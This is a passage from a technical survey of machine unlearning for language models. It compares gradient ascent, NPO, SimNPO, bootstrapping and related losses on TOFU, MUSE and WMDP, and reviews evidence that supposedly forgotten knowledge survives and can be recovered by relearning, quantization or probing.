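Researchers call this combination gradient difference. It also trains the model to raise the likelihood of retained answers, which gradient ascent alone does not do. However, the ascent term is still unbounded, and the weights still grew excessively in the experiments in *Stable Forgetting*.

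Zhang and colleagues called the usual outcome catastrophic collapse. Model utility quickly drops to zero. Forget quality improves briefly and then drops too, and the model ends up producing gibberish.

### The G-effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, explain the collapse through the way gradient ascent weights individual tokens. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself:

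$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

So a token whose probability has fallen to 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, while a token whose probability is still close to 1 gets a weight near 1. They consider this inverse-likelihood weighting the main cause of excessive unlearning.

The gradient with respect to the logit stays bounded despite the factor $1/p$. Under a softmax, the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $p$ cancels the factor that would make the gradient vanish as $p$ approaches zero and leaves $1-p$, which never exceeds one.

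To measure the damage, the team defined the G-effect as the inner product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some set of data. A negative value means that the next small unlearning step will make the model worse at predicting those data, which is the aim on the forget set but a side effect elsewhere. For gradient ascent, the G-effect on retained data is minus the average of $\langle g_r, g_f\rangle$.

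They tracked the G-effect while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU in about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, it fell from about zero to −350,000 on the forget set. It followed a similar course on a similar scale on the retained data, so the model was losing what it should keep about as fast as what it should forget. The most extreme values came between steps 20 and 40, and layers 1 to 11 contributed more than the middle and later layers. The total G-effect then moved back towards zero, which means only that later steps did less additional harm.

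The output layer was an exception, as its G-effect stayed large. Wang and colleagues suspect that scaling this layer's weights kept lowering the loss, which would agree with the unbounded growth that *Stable Forgetting* derives. These experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the absolute figures mean less than the comparison between the two sets of data.

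### Deriving negative preference optimization from DPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the downward push of gradient ascent but weakens it as the answer becomes less probable. Zhang and colleagues obtained it by taking DPO and deleting the chosen response. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model, here the model before unlearning. The DPO loss for a pair is then

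$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r^+ - \beta\log r^-\big)$$

An unlearning dataset has something to put in the place of the rejected response, namely the answer to forget, but nothing to put in the place of the chosen one. Removing the first term leaves $-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-a) = \log(1+e^a)$, this equals $\log(1+r^\beta)$. With a constant in front to set the scale, the NPO loss is

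$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

The logarithm of one plus a positive number is positive, so this loss never goes below zero. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

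Training starts from the reference model, where $r=1$ and $W=1$, so the first step is exactly a step of gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer loses probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is about 0.54 after the log-probability has fallen by 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and about 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any $r$, so $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

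DPO's weight depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it does not slow the decline in this way. If both responses lose 50 nats of log-probability, the margin is unchanged and the weight is still at its initial value of one half.

A rough calculation shows how strong the brake is. Suppose that a step at full weight always lowers the answer's log-probability by one nat. With $\beta=0.1$, the number of steps needed for a given fall is approximately:

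| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 10 | 14 |
| 50 nats | 50 | 760 |
| 100 nats | 100 | 110,000 |

The two methods hardly differ over the first 10 nats. Beyond that, NPO slows to a crawl, though it never stops.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove this difference for logistic regression with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent. Their theorem requires that the $n$ examples to forget do not outnumber the input dimensions and that their inputs are linearly independent. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by $n$. The inputs and the starting parameters have bounded size, and for NPO the step size $\eta$ is at most 1. After $t$ steps, the distance from the initial model is then, up to constants,

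$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta\, t}{n}\Big)$$

Gradient ascent moves away linearly and NPO logarithmically, which the team describes as exponentially slower.

The distance in this theorem is the change in the model's logits on the forget examples, with no retain set involved. The result therefore bounds how fast the forgotten answers move. Its link to collapse is an inference that if the forgotten answers move less, overlapping answers should too. The theorem also assumes near-orthogonal inputs, which excludes most of the interference between examples that similar TOFU answers would produce.

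The language-model experiments used AdamW, which partly cancels a uniform shrinkage of the gradient, so a falling $W$ may slow real training less than the theorem suggests. The fall in $W$ still changes how much each forgotten answer counts relative to the others, and how much forgetting counts relative to a retain loss.

In a small synthetic experiment that did include retained data, the team drew 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep from two different distributions, and trained a classifier on fixed random features. Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on the forget set but kept drifting away from it on the retain set, even with a retain loss. With NPO and a retain loss, the drift on the retain set grew slowly and then levelled off.

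### The 2024 experiments on TOFU

The TOFU experiments in the same paper ran each method on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs with five random seeds. That model has long been superseded, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

With gradient ascent on the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically, with or without a retain loss. On the 5% and 10% tasks it peaked early, below 0.05, and then fell to minute values. Stopping at the peak would limit the damage, but the timing of the peak varied from case to case, and the team found no pattern in it.

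NPO's forget quality instead rose to a plateau. At 5%, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility, and at 20% and 30% it was again the only method to pass 0.05. At 50%, its forget quality reached only about 0.001 with the default settings. With the weight of the retain loss raised to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55 in both.

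The results for the largest forget sets are less certain because the team measured forgetting only on the standard 10% subset and used it as a proxy for the rest. They did this because TOFU supplies the paraphrases and false answers for only part of the data.

Besides protecting utility, the retain loss improved forget quality on the 10% task as its weight rose from 0 to 2, but forget quality declined when the weight went up to 5. The retain loss likely helped because forget quality measures how closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one, which answers questions about unknown authors fluently but wrongly. To resemble it, the unlearned model has to keep its grammar and its habits of answering. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves these while the NPO term removes the facts. NPO with a retain loss did give answers in the usual template but with the wrong details.

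### "I don't know" as the chosen response

A developer can also write chosen responses for an unlearning dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO with "I don't know" or a similar sentence as the chosen response and the answer to forget as the rejected one. The models stayed fluent, but they also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-knowledge questions. None of these runs reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5% or 10% task.

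Adding "I don't know" as a chosen response changes the kind of damage, because the upward push on it spreads to other questions through the same shared parameters that spread the downward push. "I don't know" is also the wrong target, because a model that had never read about an invented author would tend to make something up.

The size of the side effect depends on the model. On the 1% task, Pang and colleagues found that DPO with a retain loss lowered the utility of the older and smaller OPT-2.7B from 0.51 to 0.33, while Llama-2-7B kept a utility of 0.63.

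Training on "I don't know" without pushing down the original answers is even less effective for forgetting. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B and a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained data. They used a score called ES, which is high when the model has the original text stored. On the forget set, ES rose from 0.77 before unlearning to 0.84 after. Gradient ascent brought both ES and model utility to zero, so in this comparison the negative gradient caused both the forgetting and the damage.

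### Changing the weight

Later methods mostly keep the downward push on likelihood but change its strength. In the table, $q = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and $p_t$ is the probability of a single token.

| Method | Weight on the downward push | What makes the weight fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ | Nothing |
| NPO | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ | The answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model |
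| SimNPO | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\cdot 2q^\beta/(1+q^\beta)$ | The answer's average token probability falls |
| Weighted gradient ascent | $p_t^{\,\alpha}$ for each token | That token's probability falls |
| Smoothed gradient ascent | A constant, with extra terms for other answers | Nothing |

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses of NPO. First, every answer begins with $r = 1$, so NPO's weighting does not slow unlearning at the start. In the paper's experiments, most weights were close to 1 during the first epoch, when NPO also lost more utility than the paper's own method. Second, NPO measures progress relative to the reference model. If two answers now have the same probability but the model had memorized one of them, NPO pushes that one down less because it has fallen further, even though the model is now equally likely to produce either.

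SimNPO replaces the ratio $r$ with the average token probability $q$, so it needs no reference model. The idea comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses length-normalised probabilities. For a 20-token answer and $\beta = 1$, the weight is about 0.047 if the average token probability is 0.9, and 0.009 if it is 0.1. An answer that was already improbable is therefore pushed down only weakly from the first step.

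The factor $1/|y|$ normalizes for answer length. Under NPO, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Fan and colleagues argue that long answers are easier to forget and that NPO optimizes them more than necessary. A simpler contributing cause is that an answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to dominate each update when answers are weighted equally.

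On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B-chat, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58, compared with a utility of 0.62 before unlearning. The difference in forget quality is smaller than it looks, because at either p-value the test found no difference from the retrained model. SimNPO's advantage was clearer on the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books. There, knowledge of the retained text fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO. On the news part, the scores were close, falling from 54.3 to 39.7 with SimNPO and to 37.6 with NPO.

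Because SimNPO drops the reference model, nothing in its loss controls how far the model moves from its starting point, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out. The paper reports that utility fell steeply even with a retain loss.

Based on their diagnosis, Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's log-probability by $p_t^{\,\alpha}$ to counteract the factor $1/p_t$. If training treats this weight as a constant within each step, setting $\alpha = 1$ is equivalent to minimising the token's probability instead of its logarithm. They used $\alpha = 5$ for the smaller tasks and $\alpha = 7$ for the 10% task. With $\alpha = 5$, a token at probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.59 and one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.03. Training therefore acts almost only on tokens that the model still predicts with confidence, and barely penalises improbable tokens, where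 a penalty would squeeze the alternatives most.

The results depend heavily on the measure. These are the scores for the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, where all methods also had a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained data:

| | ES on retained data | ES on the forget set | Model utility | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
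| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −16.3 |

Weighted gradient ascent easily beat NPO on ES and utility but did worse on forget quality, where all the methods were far from passing. With Phi-1.5, a smaller model, weighted gradient ascent beat NPO on forget quality too.

The disagreement comes partly from a difference in aims. ES measures how completely the data has been removed, while forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the data. Wang and colleagues chose their settings for complete removal, which may also be why their NPO runs failed a test that NPO had passed in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues. NPO's score on TOFU evidently depends a good deal on who tuned it and which aim they tuned it for.

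Smoothed gradient ascent, from Pang and colleagues, pairs each answer to forget with several "normal" answers, such as similar entries from the retain set or harmless text written by another model, and includes them in the same update. A smoothing rate sets the balance between the two, and at a rate of zero the method is plain gradient ascent. The normal answers serve as a small retain set chosen to resemble each forgotten answer, but the method has no mechanism for slowing the ascent as the forgotten answer becomes less likely.

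The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the mixing, because its description of the training labels and its loss formula give the normal answers opposite signs. Negative rates worked best in most of its experiments. Under the label description, a negative rate trains the model towards the normal answers and pushes it harder against the answer to be forgotten, which is at least a plausible method.

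The gains varied by model. On the 1% task, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Phi-1.5. Llama-2-7B stayed at 0.007 with normal answers from the retain set but reached 0.27 with answers written by GPT-4o-mini.

A test with text from a Harry Potter novel shows the limits of smoothing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it chooses among. Gradient ascent raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity from 16 to about $10^{71}$. Smoothed ascent, at the best smoothing rate for this measure, raised it to about 670,000, which still makes the model useless. Llama-2-7B fared better, with its perplexity rising from 9 to 47 after gradient ascent and to 11 after smoothed ascent.

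### What NPO slows and what it leaves in place

NPO's loss is bounded below, but it would reach that bound only if the forgotten answer had zero probability. The weight $W$ is always positive, so every step still pushes the answer's probability down, even after it has fallen below what the retrained model would assign. The reference model changes the strength of this push but never reverses it. NPO therefore delays the overshoot of gradient ascent long enough that ordinary training runs end before it happens.

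The weight also doesn't change the overlap between answers. For a single forgotten answer, $W$ multiplies the whole update, so it reduces the forgetting and the side effect $\langle g_r, g_f\rangle$ by the same factor. Any improvement in the trade-off between them must come from stopping sooner or from weighting the forgotten answers better. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of better weighting. NPO tended to give more weight to answers whose removal did little harm to retained data, though these also contributed less to forgetting, and some answers whose removal was harmful still got weights of 0.4 to 0.6. When they applied the NPO weight to each token separately, the harm to retained data became much smaller relative to the forgetting.

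Without a retain loss, slowing the unlearning may not be enough to preserve the knowledge a model should keep. On the news part of MUSE, NPO alone reduced the score for knowledge of the retained articles from 55.2 to zero, as gradient ascent did. With a retain loss, NPO reduced it to 40.5. Pang and colleagues took these figures from an earlier comparison.

Even then the losses are considerable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO reduced model utility by 17% on average across the three TOFU tasks. The combined score can also hide a larger loss in one of its components. In the 5% experiment of Fan and colleagues, NPO with a retain loss lowered utility only from 0.62 to 0.57, but overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Scores on real authors and general facts hardly changed. The damage was concentrated in the answers most like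 the forgotten ones, as we would expect if overlapping gradients caused it.

Some researchers doubt that any form of ascent can reach the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the failure to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model should do about as well on it as on any new data. Lowering performance on the forget set below that level also harms performance on new data. In a logistic-regression example, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moved the model steadily away from the retrained one. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) argues that the usual objective for trading off retaining and forgetting reduces to retraining when the ascent term has zero weight, and that any positive weight adds active forgetting that retraining does not contain.

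The objection applies most directly to gradient ascent with a retain loss, and stopping at the right time could still leave a model close to the target for a while. TOFU's forget sets also consist of whole authors, which makes them easier to separate from the rest of the data than a random sample would be. But practical results so far support the doubters. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and found none that produced the equivalent of a retrained model. They credit NPO with better stability than gradient ascent, but class both as suppressing what the model outputs under ordinary prompts. Neither loss specifies where the probability of a forgotten answer should go, and some of it can go to paraphrases of the same fact.

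## Where the probability of a forgotten answer goes

Unlearning is supposed to lower the probability of the forgotten answer, which raises the probability of other responses. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined which responses gain on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They found two very different outcomes, both of which score as successful forgetting on the usual metrics.

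### Gibberish and paraphrase

Gradient ascent produces the first outcome. After Llama 3.2 1B had unlearned 10% of the authors this way, Li and colleagues asked it about the professions of one author's parents, and it repeated the word "always" over and over. The original answer's probability, the overlap in wording and the truth-ratio score were all zero. Llama 3.1 8B did the same, even when asked about authors it should have retained, who wrote *Norwegian Wood*, or where the Acropolis is. The probability went to the same irrelevant word in every context, which suggests damage to shared parameters more than a shift among likely answers.

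The second outcome comes from negative preference optimization (NPO), which weakens the downward push as the answer becomes less probable. The original model answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." TOFU's probability score for the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning, where standard metrics indicate forgetting although the model still gives the same information in other words.

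Some of their examples are more convincing than others. In one, the question is how Baghdad, "where Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary was born", influenced his work, and they count the model's mention of Baghdad's history and culture as a leak. Any fluent model could write that from the question alone. "English", another of their examples, is also easy to guess. A clearer case is a book title, "The Village That Vanished", which the 8B model still gave in full when the probability score for the original sentence had fallen to 0.17.

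### The likelihood-band experiment

Li and colleagues attribute the paraphrases to the squeezing effect, in which the softmax moves the lost probability to responses that the model already found likely. They tested this on the 10% task in three steps:

1. They collected varied responses from the original model with beam search, a method that extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel. They then sorted the responses by probability into a high band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and a low band (the rest).
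2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how close each response was in meaning to the original answer. It also rated the answers of a model unlearned with NPO and of a model retrained without the forgotten authors.
3. They tracked the log-probabilities of the bands while gradient ascent and NPO were running.

Responses in the high band were closest in meaning to the original answers. NPO's answers scored slightly below that band and above the middle one, while the retrained model's were considerably less similar. The retrained model can also guess "English" or take a hint from the question, so such guessing can't fully explain how similar NPO's answers are to the originals.

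Under both losses, the log-probability of responses in the high band first rose as the target's fell. Gradient ascent later made these responses unlikely too, whereas NPO kept them likely. So a model trained with gradient ascent appears to paraphrase the target before it produces gibberish, and NPO's shrinking weight leaves the model at the paraphrasing stage.

The early rise in the paraphrases' probability is informative because responses that share words and meaning with the target often fall with it. To first order, a paraphrase can rise only if the inner product of its gradient with the target's is negative. This is plausible for a memorised answer because it starts as the model's top choice, and penalising the top choice tends to raise the alternatives.

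Other responses would become somewhat more likely even without squeezing. If the target sentence had a probability of 0.7 and vanished, rescaling the rest would multiply the probability of every other response by 3.3, a gain of 1.2 nats in log-probability. Under squeezing, likely responses should also gain more than unlikely ones. The concentration in the high band fits this, but Li and colleagues did not compare the size of the gains with what rescaling alone would produce.

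Their judging prompt also contradicts itself, defining a score of 5 both as identical meaning and as successful unlearning, which would require a different meaning. In the band experiment they read high scores as similarity. Later they read high scores for their own methods as better forgetting, which makes sense only if they reversed the scale in between. The band experiment is easier to trust than the later comparison because its bands fall in the order one would expect if high scores mean similarity.

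### The probability seesaw

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, had described a similar effect for single tokens. They used KnowUnDo, a set of GPT-4-written questions about sensitive content, and compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. They call the effect the "probability seesaw" because lowering the target token's probability raises the probability of others.

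Which tokens gain probability depends on the shape of the original distribution. Llama-2-7b-chat gave substantial probability to several tokens. After NPO, the second-ranked token moved to first place, and it could still lead to a sensitive answer. After gradient ascent, the probability lay on random tokens. Xu and colleagues interpret these two outcomes as successive stages. Gemma-2-2b-it concentrated its probability on one token, and suppressing that token spread the probability almost evenly over random tokens.

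Simple arithmetic shows the same contrast. Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35. If the target's probability drops to zero and the others are rescaled to sum to 1, the runner-up rises to 0.78. If the target instead starts at 0.97 and thirty other tokens have 0.001 each, each of the thirty rises to about 0.03, and the next token is close to a random pick among them.

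The two stages are less certain than the contrast between the models, because the stages are inferred from snapshots of models trained with different losses. Both models were also trained with a retain loss and a method that updates only the most relevant parameters. Li and colleagues' log-probability curves are better evidence for the order of events, since they cover the whole of training for each loss.

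The single-peak rule also can't fully explain what happens to complete sentences. The TOFU model gave its original sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa a probability score of 0.98, yet after NPO, it produced a fluent paraphrase. Once the sentence begins with "She" instead of the author's name, every later token has a new context, and the model can still use what it knows to reach "English".

NPO does not always fail by paraphrasing. Xu and colleagues combined it with two kinds of retain penalty on Llama-2-7b-chat. One was ordinary training on the retain set, and the other was a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on that set close to the original ones. They counted an answer as forgotten if it left out most of the key names and details or contradicted the reference answer. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

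| Dataset | Retain penalty | Forgotten answers | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% task | Training on the retain set | 100% | 1.25 |
| TOFU, 10% task | KL penalty | 68% | 3.76 |
| KnowUnDo | Training on the retain set | 99% | 1.12 |
| KnowUnDo | KL penalty | 82% | 4.65 |

With one penalty the model forgot nearly everything but wrote gibberish, and with the other it wrote much better but leaked more. So the same forgetting loss can lead to either failure, depending on the rest of the objective.

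### Penalising the model's own likely answers

If the lost probability goes to responses the model already favours, an unlearning method could penalise those responses too. Li and colleagues call this approach bootstrapping and propose two versions.

The token version, BS-T, changes the target at each position of the forgotten answer. Let $e$ be the vector that puts all its weight on the original token $y$. Let $q$ be the model's own distribution over its $k$ likeliest tokens, rescaled to sum to one. BS-T mixes the two and minimises

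$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\Big[\sum_i \big\langle t_i, \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big\rangle\Big], \qquad t = (1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\, q$$

Training treats $q$ as a constant within each step. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives gradient ascent.

The sequence version, BS-S, samples up to five full responses to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set. It can sample them once before training or repeatedly from the current model. Li and colleagues sampled repeatedly, which makes part of the negative gradient on-policy. Both versions normally run with a retain loss.

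BS-T penalises likely alternatives less than its description suggests. Suppose again that training can set each logit independently, and let $P$ be the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. For an alternative token $v$ among them, one step of size $\eta$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - \lambda q_v) = \eta\, p_v\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{P}\Big)$$

This is still an upward push unless $P$ is smaller than $\lambda$. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ was 0.2 and $k$ was 10, so BS-T would lower an alternative's logit only if the ten most likely tokens held less than 20% of the probability. If they hold all of it, the update is gradient ascent multiplied by $1-\lambda$.

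This fits the finding that changing $k$ from 5 to 50 made little difference. It doesn't explain why BS-T scored 0.63 on the 10% task when gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.50, since Li and colleagues had already tuned the balance between forgetting and retaining for gradient ascent. The gain may come from the distribution flattening during training, which lowers $P$, or from the temperature that BS-T can apply to smooth $q$. In either case, the gain is weak evidence that penalising likely tokens works as intended. BS-S is a more direct test, because each sampled response enters the loss as an answer to forget.

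### How much bootstrapping improves the scores

Li and colleagues compared the methods in OpenUnlearning, a shared code base for unlearning benchmarks, and tuned each one by grid search. They included methods that lower the probability of answers, as well as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the hidden embeddings of the text to be forgotten in a random direction.

The TOFU columns below give an aggregate score for Llama 3.1 8B, the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. Higher is better. The last three columns give Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, so lower accuracy is better, and chance is 0.25. MMLU tests general knowledge.

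| Method | TOFU 1% | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Retrained model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
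| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

BS-S has the best TOFU score in every column. It leads the next-best existing method by 0.06 on the 5% task but leads NPO by only 0.01 on the 10% task, where BS-T ties with NPO. SimNPO does badly on TOFU because it barely forgets. Its forgetting score on the 10% task was 0.18, compared with 0.57 for NPO. On WMDP, NPO had already brought accuracy close to chance, so the main benefit of BS-S over NPO is ten more points on MMLU. RMU performs about as well as BS-S.

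The aggregate score is also a poor test for spurious unlearning. As *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) points out, it keeps rising when a model forgets more than the retrained model has. On the 10% task, NPO's forgetting score of 0.57 matched the retrained model's, so by this measure NPO needed no further improvement. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, both bootstrapped methods forgot more than the retrained model. They reduced verbatim recall and factual knowledge to zero, while the retrained model scored 0.14 and 0.30.

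NPO does much worse on forget quality, TOFU's own, stricter test of whether an unlearned model matches the retrained one. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of 0.00 for NPO on the same 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B. The training settings differed from those of Li and colleagues, but the contrast shows how a model can match the retrained one on an aggregate measure and still differ from it in its answers.

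The sample answers after bootstrapping are mixed. After BS-T, Llama 3.2 1B gave the fluent but false answer that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's works are "predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect", much like what a retrained model might produce. After BS-S, the answer to the same question broke down into phrases such as "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". This is a risk of BS-S because it keeps penalising the model's own samples even after the model has lost the fact and they no longer contain anything to forget.

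### Did the probability move, or did the knowledge stay?

The model may produce paraphrases because unlearning moved probability onto them, or because unlearning blocked only one way of stating the fact and never removed it. Both can be true, since a paraphrase can gain probability only if the model can still produce the fact. Penalising the likeliest paraphrases should largely solve the problem if it is mainly the shift in probability, but if the knowledge is intact, other ways of eliciting it will remain.

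The early rise of the high band is direct evidence that probability moves, but one ablation in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* is less favourable to this explanation. Li and colleagues used the NPO loss inside BS-S, so that NPO also penalised the model's sampled responses, where the probability supposedly goes. The aggregate score was 0.63, the same as for NPO alone, although this measure may be too crude to detect paraphrases.

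Kim and colleagues explain that losses such as NPO suppress only the tokens of the original answer, so a different early token can lead back to the same fact. This explanation doesn't depend on probability moving. Their measurements also suggest that much of the suppression falls on tokens that don't carry the fact. A model that had never trained on the forgotten authors still predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, given the text before each one. Those tokens are mostly grammar and stock phrasing, and an unlearning loss can lower the probability of the whole sentence by suppressing them while leaving the fact intact.

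Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten answers back, and that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. They made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it briefly on one of two harmless datasets and asked for the forgotten authors' full names. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, and its text included their names. The other contained questions asking for different authors' full names in the same sentence format.

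After enough unlearning steps, the model no longer gave the names. Training on the second dataset then restored far more of them than training on the first, even though the second dataset didn't contain them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the second dataset brought names back, while the questions about the same authors restored none. The same pattern held for NPO. This is the strongest evidence that the knowledge stayed, because a model can't learn a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from questions about other people, and the test counted only exact full names. The names must have survived unlearning, and training on the same sentence format made them accessible again.

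Smaller changes can also expose forgotten answers. When Xu and colleagues rounded an NPO model's parameters to a lower-precision format, its forgetting rate on KnowUnDo fell by 18.2%. Rounding can't add facts to a model, so the recovered answers were still encoded in its parameters.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for forgotten answers inside the network. For each layer, they trained a small decoder on 80% of the forget set to produce the answers from the hidden embeddings, then tested it on the remaining 20%. The decoders recovered forgotten material after NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. In one case, the NPO model gave 2004 as the year of an event in a news article, while a decoder at layer 28 recovered the correct year, 2005.

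A decoder can pick up some of this from its own training data, especially if that data includes other questions about the same author. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test by sampling 64 answers from each unlearned TOFU model. The leakage score was 84.3 before unlearning and still 75.9 after NPO, although the score for a single answer fell from 26.7 to 18.6. But with 64 attempts, a model can also guess correctly. RMU scored 96.7, higher than the original model, which suggests that the test partly rewards varied guesses. The comparison does not include a retrained model, which would show how much guessing contributes.

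*Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", also proposes the retrained model as the standard. A retrained model may give some probability to answers like the forgotten ones if the remaining data support them, so a similar answer isn't always a leak. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the true one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that a model that always picks the most likely token can answer wrongly and still assign noticeable probability to the true answer.

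On balance, the evidence that the model keeps the knowledge is stronger than the evidence that shifted probability causes the leaks. Squeezing helps explain which sentence the model produces once unlearning blocks its usual one. The relearning and rounding results explain why that sentence can still contain the fact. This supports Shankar and colleagues, who class NPO as a method that suppresses outputs.

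### Giving the probability somewhere to go

Another approach is to choose what replaces the forgotten answer. ReLearn, proposed by Xu and colleagues, has no negative gradient. A language model rewrites each forget question in several ways and writes relevant but vague answers, for example that fans can reach someone through "conventional electronic communication channels". Ordinary training then raises the probability of these answers, along with that of the retain set and some general data.

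On TOFU, ReLearn forgot 81% of the answers it was meant to forget and kept 98% of those it was meant to retain, with a fluency score of 4.76. NPO with training on the retain set forgot nearly everything but kept only 54%. ReLearn's forgetting on KnowUnDo also persisted when the parameters were converted to the coarser number format. But a model retrained without the forgotten data probably wouldn't give a vague answer like "I don't know".

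*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* tries to estimate the retrained model's predictions directly. On forgotten answers, its training target lowers the probability of the memorised token and raises the probability of alternatives that the retain set supports. Unlike gradient ascent or NPO, it specifies what should become more likely as well as less likely, much as a preference pair does with its chosen and rejected responses.

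## IPO, SimPO and other losses that rank pairs of responses

Unlike most unlearning data, a preference pair includes a response that should become more likely as well as one that should become less likely, but DPO often makes both less likely. Many other losses have been proposed for the same data. On a single pair, nearly all of them combine the same two gradients, $g_w$ and $g_l$, and differ mainly in the update weights $d_w$ and $d_l$. Comparing them helps to locate the cause of likelihood displacement, because a change of loss can alter only the balance between the two gradients and leave the model, the data and the negative gradient in place.

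### Five losses and their update weights

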